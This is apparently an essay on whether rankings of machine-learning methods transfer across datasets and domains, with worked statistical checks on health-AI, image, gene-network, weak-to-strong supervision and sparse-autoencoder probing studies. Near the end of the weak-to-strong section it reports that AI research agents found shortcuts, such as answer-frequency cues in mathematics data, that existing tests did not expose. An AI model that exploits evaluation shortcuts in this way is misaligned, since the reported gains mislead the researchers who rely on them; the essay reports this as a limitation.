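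The hospital can test for this problem before labelling any records. If it expects to have 200 labelled records, it can train A and B on random sets of 200 film reviews and see whether A still does better. If A doesn't, the ranking from 20,000 reviews is a poor guide for the hospital, even if the two domains are otherwise alike.

### Two sets of hospital records

Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, retrained 12 methods on two sets of American hospital records. MIMIC-IV covers about 365,000 patients, 18% of whom had a stay in intensive care, while NWICU covers about 26,000, 90% of whom had one. They assigned one AI coding agent per method to re-implement it, so that each method would get roughly equal attention.

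Every task was binary. For each hospital dataset, experts defined ten clinical tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days of going home. A random generator created another ten by picking an event in the records and a period of time, such as whether a patient would have a tube-feeding measurement within 30 days. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

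Pollet and McDermott define a task-level reversal by comparing a single task with the average over all ten tasks in the same group. If d(task) is the gap between two methods on one task and d(average) is the gap between their average scores, a reversal occurs when

d(task) × d(average) < 0

Twelve methods make 66 pairs, so each group of ten tasks gives 660 comparisons.

| | Randomly generated tasks | Clinical tasks |
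|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 8.3% reversed | 15.2% reversed |
| NWICU | 10.9% reversed | 16.7% reversed |

These rates are lower than the 40% of pairs that swapped between single datasets in the activity benchmark, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Here the tasks in a group share one hospital's records, and the average includes the task under comparison. Some of the methods also differ greatly in performance. BEHRT, a network that reads mainly diagnoses, came last on average in all four groups, so pairs that include it rarely reverse.

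Pollet and McDermott also compared the average rankings between groups, which agreed on 76% to 92% of pairs of methods. A decision-tree system that uses millions of features always came first, and the same three methods always took the last three places. The last column of the table therefore counts swaps only among the other eight methods, which make 28 pairs. These counts and the 89% in the second row come from the average scores that Pollet and McDermott report.

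| Rankings compared | Pairs in the same order, of all 66 | Swaps among the middle eight methods, of 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks, MIMIC-IV against NWICU | 92% | 4 |
| Clinical tasks, MIMIC-IV against NWICU | 89% | 7 |
| MIMIC-IV, generated against clinical tasks | 91% | 6 |
| NWICU, generated against clinical tasks | 76% | 15 |

Changing the hospital affected the order less than changing the kind of task within NWICU, where more than half of the pairs among the middle eight methods swapped. A decision-tree method that uses a small set of clinically chosen measurements ranked third on NWICU's clinical tasks but eighth on its generated ones. RETAIN, a neural network from 2016, ranked ninth on the clinical tasks and third on the generated ones. Some of these swaps are between nearly tied methods, since five of the middle eight were within two points of each other on the clinical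 tasks.

The length of a task's prediction window may explain some of the swaps. Before training on the tasks, one of the two best neural networks learned to predict the next event in a record, and the other learned to predict the time until various events. Pollet and McDermott expected the second network to do relatively better on tasks with longer windows. The correlation between window length and the second network's relative performance was 0.80 on NWICU, which was significant, but 0.48 on MIMIC-IV, which was not. With ten tasks per hospital, this evidence is only suggestive.

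They conclude that randomly generated tasks, which need no medical expertise, are good enough for a first comparison of methods. The evidence supports this for finding the best and worst methods. To rank the methods in between, where A and B might be, a researcher should use the kind of task the method will eventually perform.

### Moving the trained models

A hospital that can't train its own models needs evidence from studies that test models on datasets they weren't trained on. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) trained four language models on each of 17 English datasets and tested them on all 17. Every dataset had the same binary task, deciding whether a sentence is an argument, but the sentences came from sources such as presidential debates, medical abstracts, Wikipedia and Twitter.

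The average macro-F1 score was 0.79 when training and test sentences came from the same dataset. On other datasets, 97% of the results were below 0.79, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5.

To find out what the models had learned, Feger and colleagues deleted punctuation and words such as "because" and "therefore", removing about half of the words in each sentence. This should have made arguments much harder to recognize, but the three standard models' average scores on unfamiliar datasets fell by at most 0.02, which suggests that the models had been relying mostly on topic words. A model that associates "abortion" or "vaccine" with arguments can do well on one dataset and badly on another.

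Some of the drop comes from the labels. The 17 datasets define an argument differently, and the labels in one of them depend only on five markers such as "so" and "if". Models scored 0.96 on that dataset when trained on it, but only 0.51 to 0.57 when trained on the other 16. No method can do well on two datasets if their labels contradict each other.

The study shows that trained models do badly on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show that a ranking of methods fails to carry over. It also ranks the four models on unfamiliar data. WRAP, which had extra training meant to help it recognize arguments on any topic, ranked first. When the models were trained on 16 datasets and tested on the one left out, WRAP came first or tied for first on 11 of the 17. But half of its overall lead over the runner-up came from the Twitter dataset, and Feger and Dietze had created both that dataset and WRAP. Without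 that dataset, WRAP's average lead is less than 0.01.

The order of trained models held up much better in image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes. They collected images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. They scored a decade's worth of existing models on the new test sets, without retraining the ones they could download.

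Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models' order barely changed. AlexNet, an early neural network, ranked 64th on both the old and the new ImageNet images. The fourth-ranked model moved up to first, but it effectively tied with the previous leader, as both scored 72.2% on the new images.

Better models also lost less accuracy. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 additional points on the new ones for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If researchers had overfitted their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy.

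A new test set from the same source is a very mild domain change. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a stronger test by Salaudeen and Hardt, who took six well-known learning algorithms that had each improved results on ImageNet and trained them on ImageNot, a different set of images. The gains were similar to those on ImageNet. This test is also closer to the question about A and B because it involved retraining.

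The ImageNet order is less reliable near the top of the ranking and on images unlike ordinary photographs. *Are we done with ImageNet? (2020)* reports scores on the same images with improved labels. The old scores predicted the new ones closely among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the best. *LOVM (2023)*, a study of how to choose a pretrained image model for a new dataset, found that always following the ImageNet order missed changes in the ranking between datasets.

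### What keeps the order and what breaks it

*Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared how several kinds of change to the evaluation protocol affect the ranking of the same six methods, which infer which genes control which others. Researchers score these methods against a reference network, a database of known links between genes.

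Kendiukhov found that 19% of pairs of methods swapped places when the data came from a different tissue, such as lung instead of kidney, and 32% did when the answer key changed. Changing how the software matched gene names greatly increased the share of predictions it could score, but reversed none of the 165 comparisons. Changing the tissue swapped only 4% of pairs of methods when they judged every possible link between genes, but 31% when they judged only a biologically selected set.

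The results above can all be expressed as the share of method pairs that swap order. Rows from the same study are easier to compare than rows from different studies, because each study ranked different methods.

| What changed | Pairs that swap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How the software matches gene names | 0% | Kendiukhov |
| How researchers prepare the same tables | 2% to 15% | *STRABLE* |
| The hospital, with the same kind of task | 8% to 11% | Pollet and McDermott |
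| The kind of task, at the same hospital | 9% to 24% | Pollet and McDermott |
| The tissue | 19% | Kendiukhov |
| The answer key | 32% | Kendiukhov |
| Short text entries to long ones | 45% | *STRABLE* |

The ranking usually stays the same when a change, such as harder photographs or a different way of cleaning the data, makes the task harder or easier for every method. It shifts more often when the change favours some methods over others, as can happen with longer text, more sensor channels, less training data or a new definition of the right answer. In the previous section, adding classes had the same effect on methods that handle each class separately.

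The size of the original lead also matters. Two methods swap places only if the change shifts the gap towards the trailing method by more than that lead. If moving to hospital records shifted the gap by one point towards B, A's 3.0-point lead from the first dataset would shrink to 2.0, but its 0.8-point lead from the second would reverse. Kendiukhov turned this into a warning rule that flags any pair whose lead is smaller than a shift of the size seen in earlier changes. The rule caught 64% of the reversals, but only 24% of the pairs it flagged reversed, so it is better for deciding which pairs to retest than for predicting the result.

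The hospital only needs to know which method is better on its own records, so a retest would take less work than a general study of domains. It could train both methods on some of its labelled records and score them on 500 others. If the models disagree on 10% of those, McNemar's test would detect a true 3-point lead a little more than half the time. It would almost never detect a lead of 0.8 points, but the hospital would then lose little by choosing the worse method.

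## Two comparisons from AI alignment research, checked step by step

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, often compares learning methods on binary tasks. Two 2025 papers are good test cases for the checks above because one uses three datasets and the other uses 113.

### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. Researchers imitate this with a small language model in the role of the human supervisor and a large one in the role of the more capable system. The experiment has three steps:

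1. Train the small model on correct labels. It becomes the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels. The large model is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

If the student scores higher than its supervisor, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI's 2023 paper on the subject measured it as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

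PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0% means the student only matches its supervisor, and 100% means it matches the ceiling. On SciQ, a set of science questions, one supervisor scored 64.7%, the ceiling was 93.4%, and a student trained in the plain way scored 77.9%. The student gained 13.2 of the 28.7 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR was 46%.

Lang and colleagues argue that the student shouldn't always learn from the supervisor. They train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question, using correct labels from a separate set of science questions called ARC. When the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. A leading alternative is OpenAI's confidence loss, which mixes the supervisor's label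 with the student's current prediction on every example.

They tested this selective method on SciQ, on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and on CosmosQA (reading questions that need common sense). The student was always Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or the more capable Qwen-1.8B. The table shows the selective method's lead over the confidence loss.

| Supervisor and measure | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Mean | Standard deviation |
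|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, lead in PGR points | 3.8 | 25.7 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-2, lead in accuracy points | 1.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, lead in PGR points | 11.5 | 7.8 | 23.7 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen-1.8B, lead in accuracy points | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

### Why PGR becomes unstable near the ceiling

On SciQ, the selective method led by 1.1 accuracy points with both supervisors, but that lead equaled 3.8 PGR points with GPT-2 and 11.5 with Qwen-1.8B. PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, which was 28.7 points for GPT-2 and only 9.6 for Qwen-1.8B, so each point of accuracy counted three times as much with Qwen-1.8B.

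Measurement errors grow in the same way. If the student, supervisor and ceiling scores each have an independent standard error of e, and G is the gap between the ceiling and the supervisor, the standard error of PGR is roughly

(e / G) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

If PGR is 50% and each score has a standard error of one point, the standard error of PGR is about 4 points when the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling is 28.7, and about 13 when the gap is 9.6. For a gap of 1.7 it is more than 70, and the approximation breaks down because the measured ceiling could easily fall below the supervisor's score.

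*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Amazon reviews with a gap of 1.7 points between the supervisor's accuracy (67.7%) and the ceiling (69.4%). The students' accuracies ranged from 63.2% to 68.9%, and their performance gap recovered (PGR) ranged from −263% to 72%.

The ceiling can also be too low. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a student that scored 76.2% on elementary mathematics against a ceiling of 75.7%, for a PGR of 113%. The paper combines several weak models into one supervisor, so the PGR also depends on which weak baseline is used. On ARC, the student's PGR is 87% measured from a single weak model and 71% from the combined supervisor.

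On a single dataset, PGR and accuracy always put two students in the same order if they share a supervisor and a ceiling. Averages over datasets can order them differently, because PGR gives more weight to datasets with a small gap between supervisor and ceiling. For example, one of Lang and colleagues' baselines trains on the product of the supervisor's and the student's predictions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, it has a higher average accuracy than plain training (72.0% against 71.9%) but a lower average PGR (23.7% against 23.8%). A paper that reports PGR should therefore also report the three accuracies it is computed from, as Lang and colleagues do.

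### What the three datasets can show

Lang and colleagues write that their selective method "consistently outperforms competitive baselines," and it does have the highest student accuracy in all six combinations of dataset and supervisor. They also say that it "significantly outperforms" every baseline, but the main results have no error bars or significance tests.

The first check is whether each lead could come from the choice of test examples. Every SciQ accuracy in the main results is a whole number of tenths of a percent, which is what a test set of 1,000 items would produce. A lead of 1.1 points would then equal 11 items. If the two models disagreed on 10% of the items, McNemar's z would be 1.1, well below the threshold for significance. The 6.4-point lead on BoolQ would be hard to explain by the choice of test examples.

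The second check treats the datasets as the sample. With GPT-2, the 95% interval for the mean lead runs from −17 to 41 PGR points (p = 0.21), and with Qwen-1.8B from −6 to 35 (p = 0.10). A sign test on three datasets can't give a p-value below 0.25. Counting all six wins as independent would give p = 0.03, but this would be pseudoreplication because both sets of results use the same three datasets and the same large model. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the method would win on other datasets.

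The selective method's 25.7-point lead on BoolQ is so large mainly because the confidence loss failed there, producing a student worse than its supervisor (62.2% against 64.9%). The selective method led plain training by 11 PGR points. Lang and colleagues tested five refinements of plain training, and each was the strongest rival in at least one of the six combinations.

| Supervisor | Lead over the best rival, SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
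|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.1 points | 2.4 points | 1.0 points |
| Qwen-1.8B | 1.0 points | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |

This comparison is harsh, because the best of six rivals on each test set probably owes a little of its score to luck. But the leads are small enough that a change of settings can reverse some of them. When Lang and colleagues trained the "do I know this?" estimate on CosmosQA or Winogrande (a set of commonsense puzzles) instead of ARC, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 83.39% to 83.20% or 82.99%, below the best rival's 83.33%.

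The selective method also trains on correct ARC labels, which the other methods don't use. To check whether these labels explain the gains, Lang and colleagues trained a student on the ARC labels and the supervisor's labels together, without selecting between them. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the selective method beat this control by 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 points. So the selection itself seems to add about one point on these datasets.

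### More classes and other domains

All three tasks are binary, and more classes could help or hurt the selective method. The model would guess correctly by luck less often, so fewer questions would be wrongly counted as known when it learns to estimate its own knowledge, and that estimate might improve. But the student's own answers, which the method depends on, would probably also be wrong more often.

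Agrawal and colleagues show that a method for binary tasks can need redesigning for tasks with more classes. AdaBoost combines weak classifiers by giving each one a vote of ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is its error rate. Classifiers with error rates of 30% and 40% get votes of 0.85 and 0.41, so the better one counts about twice as much. For c classes, the standard extension adds ln(c − 1) to every vote.

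A language model writes an answer by choosing each token (a word or part of a word) from thousands, which is a multiclass problem. With 4,000 possible tokens, the extra term is 8.3 and the two votes become 9.1 and 8.7, so the better model counts for hardly more than the worse one. Agrawal and colleagues replaced the term with one based on the error rate of the model before training. With that change, their students beat students with a single weak supervisor by 2.0 to 3.2 points on three multiple-choice datasets. Combining supervisors therefore still helped beyond binary tasks, though with a different formula.

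The evidence is less favourable when the supervisor labels data unlike what it was trained on. Jeon and colleagues tested plain weak-to-strong training this way on 19 kinds of corrupted photographs, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them.

The confidence loss, which the selective method beat by uneven margins, did not rank consistently against plain training in these tests. It did better on wildlife photographs and tissue slides but worse on satellite images and Amazon reviews. On medical exam questions, it was ahead by 0.3 points with a smaller student and behind by 0.03 with a larger one. A lead over the confidence loss is therefore weak evidence of how well a method works in a new domain unless the paper also compares the method with plain training there.

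Neither Jeon's group nor Agrawal's tested the selective method, but Lang and colleagues tested the component it depends on. They trained the estimate of what the model knows on ARC alone and used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well it separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

| Test dataset | Trained on ARC | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.89 | 0.92 |
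| CosmosQA | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Winogrande | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Lang and colleagues conclude that the estimate generalizes to some degree across tasks and difficulties. It did so for science and reading questions, but on mathematics it was no better than chance, so the selective method would have no sound basis there for choosing between the student's and the supervisor's answers. They acknowledge that the estimate may not be robust for future systems, and that their strong and weak models differ only in size.

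A later project at Anthropic used many more attempts and ran into similar limits. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a model on a binary task, which was to judge which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% after five days.

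Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on two other binary tasks, checking mathematics answers and checking code. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best idea worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code. The selective method also relies on the strong model's abilities before training, so it may have the same weakness.

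When the researchers tried one of the best ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted too little information from the model, rather than that the idea can't work at scale. They recommend developing methods on several domains and testing them on entirely new datasets, partly because the agents found shortcuts that the existing tests on unfamiliar data didn't expose. In the mathematics data, for example, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one.

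### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a message is spam.

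Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder features than on raw activations. They chose conditions where they expected features that match human concepts to help most, such as very little training data. They collected 113 binary datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used only binary tasks because researchers mostly think of the features as on or off.

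For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The main experiments used last-token activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

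Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best validation score, and only then measures its AUROC on the test set. Picking the best of many autoencoder probes by test score would have overstated their performance. The researchers ran the procedure with and without the autoencoder probes among the options, and the difference in test AUROC shows how much a practitioner gains from having them.

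With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from 0 to 50%. Wrong labels would have corrupted the validation data too, so in those tests they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The same tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model, led to the same conclusion, although autoencoder probes did clearly better on a few datasets.

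They also tested eight datasets with altered test examples, and logistic regression on the raw activations generally held up better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test examples because it did not respond to the French phrase.

### How stronger baselines changed the result

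An earlier study by Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two explanations. The earlier study used a single dataset, which may have been one of the few that favour these probes. It also took the highest value of each feature across all tokens in the text, and did the same with the raw activations used by its baseline. Taking the maximum suits autoencoder features but works poorly on raw activations.

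To test the second explanation, they repeated the comparison on a random sample of their datasets and strengthened one side at a time.

| Autoencoder probes use | Baseline probes use | Datasets won by autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| The last token | The last token | 2.2% |
| The highest value across all tokens | The last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of the two does better in validation | The last token or a learned weighting of all tokens, whichever does better in validation | 8.7% |

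Someone who stopped at the second row could have reported that pooling made autoencoder probes nine times as likely to win, but most of that gain came from giving one side more information. Although Kantamneni and colleagues describe a sample of 60 datasets, the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If the sample was 46, the true value of the last rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 20%.

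Kantamneni and colleagues used the model layer on which the baselines did best, which may have put the autoencoder probes at a disadvantage. But they also chose the autoencoders partly by test score, which favours those probes, and they disclose this. They say that further tuning might make autoencoder probes win, and ask that the baselines get equal effort.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, is more cautious about why published results disagree. It accepts that the choice of baseline matters, because Kantamneni and colleagues showed this within one study. But another group that reported positive results had also examined pooling, so pooling alone can't explain the disagreement. Finding the cause would require both studies to use the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

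### What 113 datasets settle, and what they leave open

If the datasets were independent, the standard error of the average gap would be about one-sixth as large with 113 datasets as with three. Under the planning formula from the section on testing across datasets, 113 datasets would give 80% power to detect a mean gap of about a quarter of the gap's standard deviation across datasets. If that standard deviation were 5 AUROC points, the detectable mean gap would be about 1.3 points.

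The 113 datasets are not independent, though. They come from 27 sources, and 53 of the datasets come from just two sources, both led by the same researcher. Twenty-one datasets are about a particular two-word phrase, such as "credit card" or "blood pressure". If each source counted as one dataset, the standard error would roughly double. The evidence would still be far better than three datasets provide, and the result covers two language models and several difficult conditions.

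Kantamneni and colleagues claim that current autoencoder probes offer no consistent overall advantage, and the evidence supports this. They call the study one data point and probing a proxy for usefulness, and they acknowledge that autoencoders may be useful for other applications.

Their collection has since become a benchmark for comparing autoencoders with each other. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compares it with an older probing test that uses only five datasets. Chanin ran both tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. When the probe could use just one feature, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.009 on the older test and 0.001 on the newer one. The newer test also chooses its probe settings more carefully, so the number of datasets may not fully explain the smaller variation.

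Even so, the larger benchmark couldn't reliably rank close variants. Chanin trained four versions of one autoencoder design with three seeds each. When the probe could use 16 features, each seed produced a different winner on the 113 datasets. The collection is good at detecting a large, consistent gap but much less useful for choosing between variants that perform almost equally, as with the middle ranks in the activity benchmark.

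New designs may also look better on the smaller test. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced an autoencoder that beat the existing ones on the older five-dataset test at both layers and both levels of sparsity, but improved on them only marginally on the 113 datasets.

The 113 datasets give no direct evidence about multiclass tasks. At least 48 of them come in groups of three that use the same data but test for different classes, such as whether a news item is about politics, technology or entertainment. Each dataset has its own probe and AUROC, which measures only how well that probe orders items for one class. Choosing a single topic would also require comparing scores across probes, and a probe can order items perfectly while its scores are too high or too low relative to the others.

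The method for choosing features would also have to change. With two classes, the researcher picks the features whose averages differ most between them. With ten, the researcher could pick separate features for each class or one shared set, and the better option might depend on the data. Logistic regression on the raw activations needs no such choice. That difference might widen the baselines' lead, or autoencoders might do well with separate features for each class.

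A researcher could find out by restoring the original labels in the 16 sets of three and running the paired binary and multiclass comparison described earlier.
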